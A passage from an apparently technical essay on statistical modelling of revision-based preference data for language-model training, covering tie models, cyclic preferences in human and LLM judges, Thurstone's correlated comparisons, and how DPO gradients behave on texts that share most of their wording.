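| Davidson | 1.20 | 35% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.87 | 35% |

Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model both match the three observed shares exactly, so this sample gives no reason to prefer either. Both also assume that all 100 revisions improved on their drafts by the same amount, although some will have corrected an error and others only swapped a synonym.

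Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties. Ties add no information about the gap only when $\nu$ is free to absorb them. If $\nu$ is fixed, or if many different pairs share it, each tie is evidence that the two texts have similar scores.

### What an unedited draft records

Translators also make a judgment when they leave a draft unchanged. In the data Berger and colleagues used, translators left about 57% of the Russian segments and 6% of the German ones unchanged, but a dataset of revision pairs normally omits such segments.

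To see what that discards, count each acceptance as a tie between the machine's draft and the text the translator chose to publish, and each edit as a win for the translator. Suppose also that equal texts tie half the time, which means $\nu = 2$. Davidson's model then puts the translators about 1.9 points ahead of the Russian system and 6.8 points ahead of the German one. Without the unedited segments, both collections contain nothing but wins for the translator, and the difference between the two systems disappears. (The gaps are finite only because $\nu$ is fixed. With no recorded losses, estimating it as well would send both numbers to infinity.)

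However, an acceptance isn't quite a tie, because the translator may have thought the draft perfect or may have seen a possible improvement that wasn't worth the effort. The Rao–Kupper threshold fits the second case fairly well if $\alpha$ includes the effort of editing as well as the limits of perception. A translator paid by the word and short of time would have a high threshold, so working conditions could explain some of the difference between the Russian and German figures.

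Acceptances are also hard to use in preference training. When the chosen and rejected texts are identical, the DPO margin is zero whatever the model's parameters, so the loss is always $\log 2$ and there is no gradient. A loss with a tie option doesn't help, because the probability that a text ties with itself is always $\nu/(2+\nu)$. Berger and colleagues kept the unedited segments in their training data because one of their losses included an SFT term, which can use a good draft without a rejected text to compare it with. They removed these segments when they analysed whether models preferred post-edits to drafts.

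To turn an acceptance into a useful pair, a developer would need a text that the translator considered and rejected. Translation logs don't usually contain one. The developer could generate an alternative and ask someone to compare it with the accepted draft, but that would be a new judgment and would take extra work.

### Training with ties

Ties are common in judged data too. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counted them in three collections. GPT-4 gave both answers the same score in 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and in 12.1% of pairs in a popular subset. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two models, people declared a tie 29.4% of the time. In one pair from the UltraFeedback subset, two correct answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois each scored 8.5, yet one was labeled "chosen".

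DPO pushes these two answers apart as it would any other pair. Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both replace the Bradley–Terry formula inside DPO with the Rao–Kupper model. For a margin $m$, the losses become

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(m-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-m-\alpha) + \text{constant}.$$

The tie loss is lowest at $m = 0$ and rises equally on both sides, so training on a tie moves the margin toward zero whichever text the model favours. Chen and colleagues also built a version with Davidson's model, which behaves similarly.

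One study tested two variants of DPO that allow ties, on translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher scorer as the winner, made the results worse at almost every distance from the reference model. The variants that allow ties performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

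The trained models' margins on new pairs may matter more for revision data. When ordinary DPO was trained only on clear pairs, the model usually had a strong preference between the two equally good translations in a new tie. At $\beta = 0.1$, its margins on these ties had a standard deviation of 13.2 but averaged only 0.7, because preferences in opposite directions cancelled out. With the Rao–Kupper loss and tied pairs in the training data, the standard deviation fell to 1.3. The share of ties the model classified correctly rose from 33% to 72%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

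Guo and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs per run, replacing some of the clear pairs with ties. GPT-4 Turbo graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and the table gives the scores out of ten.

| Ties in training data | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, with tie option | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, with tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
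| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

The tie option did better than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. But its largest lead on Mistral came when the data contained no ties. In that case, the only difference from DPO is the offset $\alpha$ in the loss for clear pairs, so the gain can't come from learning about ties. Mistral's scores also fell steadily as ties replaced clear pairs, under both losses. Llama's best score, with 20% ties, is better evidence that models can learn something from tied pairs, though it is one result on a short benchmark.

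Neither study used revisions, and I'd expect unmarked ties to do more harm among revision pairs.

Chen and colleagues point out that if each text in a tied pair is equally likely to be labeled "chosen", the ideal DPO model gives the two texts the same relative probability as the reference model does, so ties keep the model near its reference. In revision pairs, the revised text is always labeled "chosen", even when the original is equally good, so training on these ties reinforces the reviser's habits.

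Repeating a comparison is one way to find doubtful labels. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times, in a different order each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers ranked first all five times. In five of six languages, training on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings gave better results than training on all of them. A developer could apply the same test to a judge who compares drafts with their revisions.

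### A chain of revisions that ends below its start

Suppose three revisers work in turn on an answer about soft-boiled eggs. The draft covers cooking, cooling and storage. The first reviser, asked to make it safer, replaces the storage advice with a long warning about salmonella. The next, asked for brevity, cuts the text to two lines and keeps only a hint of the warning. The last, asked for completeness, adds cooking times for every size of egg and squeezes out what remained of the warning. A reader might rate the four versions out of ten like this:

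| Version | Safety | Brevity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Safer version | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Shorter version | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Fuller version | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A draft is revised three times, each time to improve a different one of three criteria. Each revision raises the score on its target criterion by three points and lowers the other two scores by two points each, so the final text scores one point lower than the draft on all three criteria.

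Readers who judge each pair by whichever criterion differs most would prefer each revision to the text it came from, but they would also prefer the draft to the fuller version, which completes a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The draft would need a higher score than the fuller version, which would need a higher score than the shorter one, and so on until the draft needed a higher score than itself. If the data contained all four preferences equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit would give every version the same score and predict a 50% chance of either text being preferred in each pair.

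Revision data would contain only three of the four comparisons, since nobody compares the last version with the first. Those three fit a single ranking, with the fuller version at the top and the draft at the bottom. Adding up the ratings gives the opposite order, from 15 points for the draft down to 12 for the fuller version. A chain of revisions looks free of cycles unless a reviser happens to restore an earlier text, so it also can't show whether the balance equation from the previous section holds.

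### Cycles in human choices

The best-known demonstration of cyclic preferences in people is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance as the shaded part of a disc, so the chances of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same. Many students chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they came from opposite ends of the set.

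Tversky explained this with a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser first compares the options on the more important attribute. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the chooser picks the option that is better on that attribute, and otherwise moves on to the next one. Here the chance of winning comes first, but a difference of 1/24 is too small to count, so the chooser goes by the prize. Over four steps the ignored differences add up to 4/24, which is large enough to reverse the choice.

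Repeated editing could easily produce the same kind of cycle. If a reviser edits an answer ten times, adding one useful sentence each time, a reader who dislikes long answers may not notice the added length and may prefer each version to the one before because it has more detail. But when the same reader compares the original draft with the final version, they notice the difference in length and choose the draft.

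Tversky's experiment shows that people's choices can form cycles, but not how often they do. He selected eight of his 18 students for the main experiment because a preliminary session suggested that they were prone to cycles. People's choices also vary from one occasion to the next, so a cycle in a few choices may be due to chance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites later work, including a recent study of moral judgments, that found human choices to be transitive once the analysis allowed for this variation.

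### How often model judges produce cycles

Models now make many of the preference judgments that people used to make. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls cycles a pervasive problem for model judges, but the measured rate of cycles varies widely with the judge, the texts and the treatment of ties.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took answers from three models at a time and had a judge compare each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences were intransitive on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% however close the models were. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts changed with the order of the answers, which accounts for much of the inconsistency. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where order made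 no difference.

On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports lower rates for summaries, with cycles in at most 1.7% of triples after excluding verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries.

A judge can produce few cycles on average but many on a few documents. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle. But each document had 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For the worst document, one judge produced cycles in 30% of triples, more than the 25% expected from random verdicts.

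Many reported violations of transitivity involve ties rather than cycles of wins. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. Most of the violations they found involved ties, typically with A equal to B and B equal to C, but A different from C. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four answers contained a violation. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders, instead of declaring a tie whenever the verdicts differed, reduced that to 2.8%.

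Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, the result may not be an error. It can happen when a judge can't distinguish texts that are 0.6 points apart but can distinguish texts that are 1.2 points apart, as expected under the Rao–Kupper threshold. They tested six small models as judges on school texts and student essays. None produced a strict cycle on either collection, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples had the pattern with two ties.

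Drafts and their revisions are usually close in quality, and Xu and colleagues found the most inconsistency between close competitors. A judge of revision pairs will therefore probably be undecided more often than it produces a strict cycle, so letting it declare a tie is more useful. However, in Xu and colleagues' tests, allowing GPT-4-Turbo to declare ties made it more sensitive to order and increased the number of intransitive results.

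Some inconsistent preferences have causes other than near ties between items. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between items, varying the order and the wording. The choices were too inconsistent to be explained by any single ranking with random noise added. In a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. *Do large language models rank moral values?* likewise reports that models' moral judgments often fit no single ordering.

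Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several internally consistent rankings. Three are enough to produce a cycle. If a model uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as a sign of plural values, but the same method found nearly five rankings in one model's answers about which of two US cities has more people. That question has a right answer, so some of the "rankings" may be competing rules of thumb.

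### Models that can represent a cycle

One response is to give each text more than one number. In the general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each text has a vector $v$, and the log-odds that text $i$ beats text $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = \langle R\,v_i,\, v_j\rangle, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

in the two-dimensional case. The matrix $R$ turns a vector through a right angle, and swapping the two texts reverses the sign of the result. If the vectors have length 1 and stand at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the log-odds are $\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$. Three texts spaced evenly around a circle then behave like rock, paper and scissors. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case $v = (r, 1)$, where every vector lies on a straight line.

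Longer vectors, with $R$ repeated in blocks, can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of texts. Zhang and colleagues report almost perfect accuracy on a test of cyclic preferences, where a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than chance. They also report higher scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Each text needs only one vector, so comparing many texts takes far less computation than running a model on every pair.

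When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer for training to aim at. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the search for the highest score with a game between two models:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a model whose answers no rival model can beat more than half the time. IPO, described earlier, instead compares a model with a fixed opponent, so it can reward an answer that does well against typical answers but loses badly to a particular one.

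For the egg answers, readers who go by the largest difference also prefer the draft to the shorter version, and the safer version to the fuller one. The game's solution is then to give the draft, the safer version and the shorter version a third of the time each. A ranking learned from the revision labels puts the fuller version first, but the solution never uses it, because it would win only a third of its comparisons against that mixture.

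But the general preference model and Nash learning can't recover this from revision pairs alone, because the result depends on comparisons that the chain left out, such as the one between the draft and the fuller version. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a method for splitting a set of comparisons into a part that one ranking can explain and parts that are cyclic. For a simple chain of revisions, the cyclic parts would be zero because a chain contains no loop. A more flexible model would therefore learn nothing extra until someone judged the missing pairs.

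Even with those judgments, users may not want a mixture. Someone who asks about eggs twice could get a warning the first time and none the second. The game ensures that no rival wins a majority against the model, but it doesn't determine how much a warning is worth.

### Separate scores for each criterion

A developer can also score safety, brevity and completeness separately. Each criterion then has an ordinary ranking, and the cycle disappears. The developer has to choose weights before training on the total, which makes the trade-off explicit. With equal weights, the draft ranks first and each revision lowers the total by a point. The total won't predict the choices of readers who decide by whichever criterion differs most, but a developer may reasonably prefer it to those choices.

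Revision data can supply part of what this requires. A developer usually knows what each reviser was asked to do, and could store "safer" as the label instead of "better". But the developer would be assuming that the revision did make the text safer, and the label would leave out side effects. The reviser who was asked to make the egg answer safer also deleted the storage advice, and a judge would have to score the other criteria to capture changes like that.

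Those scores can be unreliable too. Gupta and Kumar calculated how wide a range around a model's score on a five-point scale had to be to include the human rating at least 90% of the time. The range covered about three of the five points for relevance and nearly all five for fluency, so the model's fluency score was almost useless for predicting the human rating. A total score can also hide differences between answers. UltraFeedback's overall scores combine ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well an answer conveys its own uncertainty, so two answers with the same total may be equally good on every criterion, or each may be better on a different one.

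## Why a revision is not an independent competitor

Bradley–Terry scores treat each text as a separate competitor whose performance is independent of its opponent's, but a revision contains most of its draft. A reader who dislikes the tip about cold water will dislike it in both versions of the egg answer, so that opinion can't decide which version wins. Comparing a draft with its revision therefore involves less noise than comparing two separate answers, and the same win rate reflects a smaller difference in quality.

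### How shared text removes noise

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) allowed for this before the Bradley–Terry model existed. People who compare the same two samples of handwriting several times don't always give the same verdict. Thurstone supposed that the perceived value of each item fluctuates around a typical value, and that whichever item seems better at that moment wins. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the typical values, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and $r$ the correlation between them. The full equation, which appears in Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws*, can be rearranged to give

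$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r s_1 s_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It does the same job as $\sigma$ in the Bradley–Terry model, turning a difference in score into a probability. The denominator is the noise in the comparison. When $r$ is 0, the two items contribute their noise separately. As $r$ approaches 1, their fluctuations cancel.

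For a revision pair, $r$ comes largely from the shared text. If 90% of the variance in readers' opinions of each version comes from wording that both versions contain, and the other 10% is unrelated between the versions, $r$ is 0.9. The table shows the effect of $r$ on comparisons with a quality gap of 0.5 when both standard deviations are 1. The last column gives the approximate number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

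| Correlation | Noise in the difference | Win rate of the better text | Gap inferred by assuming independence | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 64% | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.71 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 87% | 1.58 | 12 |

Thurstone described two effects that push the correlation $r$ in opposite directions. A judge in a generous mood overrates both items, which makes $r$ positive. Contrast makes it negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. He thought both effects were small enough to ignore for complex items such as handwriting, and his simpler equations set $r$ to 0. Setting $r$ to 0 is harder to defend when one item is an edited copy of the other.

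### When similarity looks like quality

Correlation would do no harm if it were the same for every pair. *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951) showed that Thurstone's simplest method then works unchanged, because every gap is stretched by the same factor and the unit of the scale is arbitrary.

Real collections mix light edits with complete rewrites, so the correlation between draft and revision varies from pair to pair. Suppose a light edit improves a draft by 0.2 and has a correlation of 0.95 with it, while a rewrite improves another draft by 0.5 and has a correlation of 0. The light edit wins 74% of comparisons with its draft, and the rewrite wins 64%. A model that assumes independence would estimate the improvements as 0.89 and 0.50, and so wrongly rank the light edit above the rewrite.

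*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) studies a general form of economic choice model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their value divided by a distance between them. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that the better option still wins more than half the time, whatever the distance. Similarity therefore distorts the apparent size of an improvement but not its direction.

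The distance depends on what the edit changes as well as how much. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes a measure in which two options with a fixed difference in value are easiest to compare when one is at least as good as the other in every respect. Correcting the egg's cooking time produces such a pair. An edit that corrects the time but deletes a useful tip might produce the same net gain, but readers would disagree more often about which version is better.

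The distance between texts also changes what a chain of revisions implies. Suppose one reviser corrects a typing error, adding 0.2 to the draft's value, and the noise in that comparison is 0.12. The corrected text beats the draft 95% of the time. Another reviser then rewrites the corrected text completely, adding 0.3, with noise of 1.18, and the rewrite beats the corrected text 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model adds the log-odds of these two results and predicts that the rewrite beats the original draft 97% of the time. Thurstone's law predicts 66% if the two sources of noise are unrelated.

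Labels from the revision rule reveal neither the gap nor the correlation, since they record both edits simply as wins.

### The advantage of a matched pair

Researchers often pair similar subjects so that whatever the two have in common can't affect the result. Evaluators of language models do the same when they give two models the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference in score on each question, because the variance of the average difference is then

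$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores on a question and $n$ is the number of questions. The numerator has the same form as the expression under Thurstone's square root. With equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.)

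Revision pairs have this advantage when the reviser keeps the topic, length and structure roughly constant. If the two egg answers differ only in the cooking time, a judge's preference must come from the cooking time. A stronger model's fresh answer might differ from the draft in the time, the tone, the length and the order of the steps, and a single preference wouldn't show which of these mattered. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked for minimal edits for much the same reason. The benefit extends to labels fixed in advance, since a correct label on a one-word change points directly at that word. (How shared wording affects DPO's updates is a separate question.)

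Matching controls only for what the reviser leaves alone, so it doesn't remove the effect of a reviser's habit, such as padding every answer. The pairs also carry no information about features that both texts share, such as the tip about cold water. If revisers never turn prose into numbered steps, the data can't show whether readers would prefer numbered steps. To find out, the developer would need readers to compare two answers that differ in format.

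### Fewer observations than pairs

A dataset may contain several revisions of the same draft. If a judge dislikes that draft unusually strongly, all its revisions benefit. Ten wins over one draft are therefore weaker evidence than one win over each of ten drafts.

Thurstone's model gives a rough idea of how much weaker. Suppose each version's own wording adds the same amount of noise to a judge's opinion, and the judge's opinion of the draft stays the same throughout. Each comparison then contains the noise of one revision and the noise of the draft. Any two comparisons with that draft share half their noise, and their verdicts have a correlation of about one third. With $m$ revisions per draft and a correlation of $c$ between verdicts, the variance of the average win rate grows by a factor of

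$$1+(m-1)c.$$

If the 200 pairs in the earlier audit example had come from 20 drafts with ten revisions each, this factor would be about 4. The sample would give about as much information as 50 independent pairs, and the interval around the 70% win rate would widen from 6 points on either side to about 13.

Effects of this size occur in practice. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when questions about the same passage were treated as related. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

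Using the same reviser repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose the true win rates of the revisers a developer might hire have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average win rate of five revisers then has a standard error of about 4.5 points from the choice of revisers alone, however many pairs each one produces. With only one reviser, the data can't be used to estimate how much revisers vary. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' dataset, for example, has this limitation because GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the revisions.

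Whether this matters depends on the question. A developer who will always use the same reviser only needs to know how good that reviser is, and can learn that from many pairs from many different drafts. Showing that revision works in general requires several revisers.

### Models for dependent comparisons

Statisticians have models for comparisons that share a judge or an item, and Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews them. The simplest to apply here uses random effects. Instead of estimating an unrelated score for each reviser, the model assumes that the revisers' effects come from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. For a sample of judged revision pairs, the log-odds that the revision wins could be

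$$\delta + a_{\text{reviser}} + b_{\text{draft}} + \beta \cdot z,$$

where $\delta$ is the average advantage of revisions, $a$ and $b$ are random effects, and $z$ describes the pair, for example by the kind of task and the size of the edit. A third random effect could allow for judges who favour revisions more than others do.

In this model, $b_{\text{draft}}$ measures how easy a draft is to improve. The draft's own quality cancels out because the revision inherits it. Estimating $b_{\text{draft}}$ separately from ordinary noise requires at least two judgments involving the same draft, preferably of different revisions.

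A single added term can't capture every kind of dependence. For instance, two revisions of the same draft may both appeal to readers who like brevity. Thurstone's approach handles this with a covariance matrix, which records how the perceived values of all the texts vary together. In Cattelan's example, 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities two at a time, and those who strongly preferred Barcelona also tended to prefer Milan.

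| Source of dependence | Possible model | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some revisers improve drafts more than others | Random effect for each reviser | Judged pairs from several revisers |
| Some drafts are easier to improve | Random effect for each draft | Several judgments per draft, preferably of different revisions |
| Readers' opinions of related texts vary together | Explicit covariance | The same judges comparing most pairs in a small set of texts |

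The covariance model needs far more data. A win rate of 87% could come from a gap of 0.5 with a correlation of 0.9 or from a gap of 1.58 with no correlation, and more judgments of the same pair can't show which. Thurstone counted the unknowns for the case where one correlation applies to every pair. With five items there are nine unknowns and ten observed win rates, but with fewer items the unknowns outnumber the win rates. So a judge would have to compare every pair among at least five versions of the egg answer, many times each.

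Even then, the correlations depend partly on assumptions. Cattelan fitted the university data with two sets of constraints that matched the choices equally well, but the correlation between Paris and St. Gallen was −0.50 with one and −0.69 with the other.

An explicit covariance matrix suits a small experiment with a few versions of one text, but for a large collection of revisions, random effects are the realistic option. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a random effect for each group assumes the same correlation within every group, and recommends checking the result against standard errors like Miller's, which don't need that assumption. Cattelan warns that the theory is incomplete when there are many items and few judges compare each pair, as in most preference datasets.

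A developer needs a sample of real verdicts before fitting any of these models, because labels from the revision rule never vary.

### What a few comparisons across drafts would add

Cattelan notes that two sets of paired comparisons can be combined only if they have an item in common. Revision pairs have no texts in common unless a draft or revision appears in more than one pair.

In the earlier egg example, draft A recommends ten minutes, and its revision A′ recommends six. Draft B is a separate answer, "Six or seven minutes, starting from boiling water", and its revision B′ adds the tip about cold water. The revision rule produces two labels, A′ over A and B′ over B, which don't show whether B is better than A′. Adding the same number to the scores of B and B′ would change how B compares with A′ without changing how well the scores fit the labels. B might be the better answer, even though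 it is labeled rejected and A′ is labeled chosen.

One more judgment could settle the whole order. If both revisions are improvements and a judge prefers B to A′, the ranking must be B′, B, A′, A. If the judge prefers A′ to B, that rules out some rankings but leaves open which draft is better and which revision is better.

A prompt with four drafts and one revision of each has four disconnected pairs. Three well-chosen comparisons are enough to connect them. A fourth would close a loop, so the developer could check whether the preferences form a cycle. By Ford's condition, finite Bradley–Terry scores would still require some verdicts to go the other way. The extra comparisons would also vary features that revisers never change, such as an answer's overall structure.

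Comparisons between answers to different prompts can also help. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset compares each text only once, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every text. Reward models avoid this problem by predicting scores from features that many texts share. This approach doesn't require the two texts in a comparison to answer the same prompt.

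They tested this with 40,000 comparisons per run, using an existing reward model with added noise in place of human annotators. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Comparisons across prompts gave better results than comparisons within a prompt. The advantage was largest when the within-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. Training on those pairs alone often produced a reward model that hardly improved the answers. When they paired the best answer with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. A follow-up, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), also found that comparisons across prompts made learning more efficient in most cases.

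Sun and colleagues' experiment does not show that revision pairs, which are often close in quality, would benefit just as much. Their simulated annotator's error rate depended only on the difference in quality, so two answers of similar quality were equally hard to compare whether they differed by one word or had nothing in common. The experiment therefore leaves out the main advantage of a revision pair, which is that the shared text makes the two answers easier to compare. It supports adding some wider comparisons to a set of revisions, but not replacing the revisions with them.

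DPO works only with answers to the same prompt, so a developer using it would have to compare drafts within a prompt or train a separate reward model.

### How seeing the draft can change the verdict

Suppose a judge sees the ten-minute draft, its six-minute revision and the separate answer B together, and picks the best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, the draft's presence doesn't affect the odds of picking the revision over B. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people's choices often violate it.

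Two well-known effects would change the revision's support in opposite directions when the draft is also an option. In the similarity effect, a new option takes votes mainly from the option it resembles, so the draft would take some support from the revision. In the attraction effect, an option gains support when another option is clearly worse than it in every respect. A draft that has been corrected is such an option, so including it could make the revision look better than it would against B alone.

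Models show both the attraction effect and the similarity effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports an attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. The effect was strongest when the favoured candidate was strictly better than the decoy. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found the similarity effect in a commercial model that sorts texts into categories. Adding a category similar to the leading wrong answer raised the odds of the right answer against that wrong answer by about 10%. Neither task involved judging prose, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger for revisions.

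Near-duplicates can mislead a reward model even if the judge is perfectly consistent. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 simulate annotators choosing between answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The annotators chose longer answers from GPT-4 over brief ones from GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. When they chose between one answer of each kind, the reward model learned this preference. When they chose among three long answers and one brief one, they still picked a long answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model favoured the brief one because the long answers split the vote, with about 23% each against 30% for the brief answer. Three revisions of one draft could split the vote against a separate answer in the same way. Comparing only two texts at a time avoids the problem.

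Comparing texts in pairs doesn't remove every effect of context, because two texts are enough to create a contrast. A reader may notice a fault in the draft beside the corrected version that they would overlook in the draft alone. Cattelan describes an extension of Thurstone's model that could represent this by giving each item an extra random effect for each item it is compared with, but statisticians haven't worked out in general what data they would need to estimate this extended model.

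Judging texts side by side may also exaggerate trivial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, influenced model judges more when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models' average scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same models still picked winners when comparing the answers directly, and often picked a different winner when asked again.

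A clear preference between two texts can be correct even when their separate scores are similar. Thurstone's law predicts this when the texts share most of their wording, because a direct comparison cancels noise that separate scores retain. Repeating the comparison helps distinguish a correct preference from a mistaken one. If the judge has noticed a real difference, its verdict should usually stay the same. The frequent reversals in *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggest that many of the preferences in that study had little basis. A stable verdict could still reflect a stable bias, such as a liking for assertive prose.

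A developer could measure the effect of seeing the draft by having some judges compare the draft with a separate answer and others compare the revision with that same answer. No judge would see both versions, and the results would also show how each compares with another answer. But the noise would no longer cancel. If the draft and the separate answer were equally good and the revision were better by 0.5, the expected win rates would be 50% and 64%. Detecting that difference would take about 200 judgments of each version, compared with 12 side-by-side judgments at a correlation of 0.9. This design therefore makes more sense as an occasional check than as a way to label a whole dataset.

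## Shared wording and the direction in which probabilities move

Shared wording helps a judge compare two texts, because the judge only has to consider where they differ. But it complicates DPO by tying the probabilities of the two texts together, so training often moves both in the same direction, sometimes down.

### What cancels and what doesn't

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the egg example, the draft and the revision both open with "Boil the egg for about". They then differ in one word, "ten" or "six", and both end with "minutes, then cool it in cold water."

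Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, work through what DPO does with such a pair. Write $\ell$ for the change in a token's log-probability since the start of training. The margin is then

$$m = \beta\Big[\ell(\text{six}) - \ell(\text{ten}) + \sum_{t\,\text{after the edit}} \big(\ell_t^{\text{revision}} - \ell_t^{\text{draft}}\big)\Big].$$

The opening words are identical and follow the same text in both answers, so their contributions and gradients cancel exactly. The closing words are also identical, but they follow "six" in one answer and "ten" in the other. The model therefore gives them slightly different probabilities, and their gradients generally don't cancel.

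If training halves the probability of the shared opening "Boil the egg for about", both answers become half as probable, but the margin and the loss stay the same. DPO therefore does not directly keep the opening's probability from falling. Fodeh and colleagues add that if the model gave those words a low probability to begin with, DPO does not directly raise it, whereas SFT would.

Training can also lower the probability of words that follow the edit. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the revision changes "ten minutes" to "six minutes", and the model gives "minutes" a probability of 0.95 after "six" and 0.90 after "ten". Suppose also that training can adjust only one raw score for "minutes", which applies in both places. Making the word more probable in the revision pushes the score up in proportion to $1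 - 0.95 = 0.05$, while making it less probable in the draft pushes the score down in proportion to $1 - 0.90 = 0.10$. The net push is downward, so a good word loses probability in both answers because its probability was already higher after the correction.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues gave an early account of this problem in *Smaug* (2024), which analysed pairs that differ by a single token. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, credit them with observing that the chosen text loses probability during DPO when the edits are small. But the direction of the effect depends on the pair. If the model gives "minutes" a higher probability after the draft's wording than after the correction's, the same arithmetic raises the score. That could easily happen when the model wrote the draft and someone else wrote the correction.

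### Why both probabilities can fall

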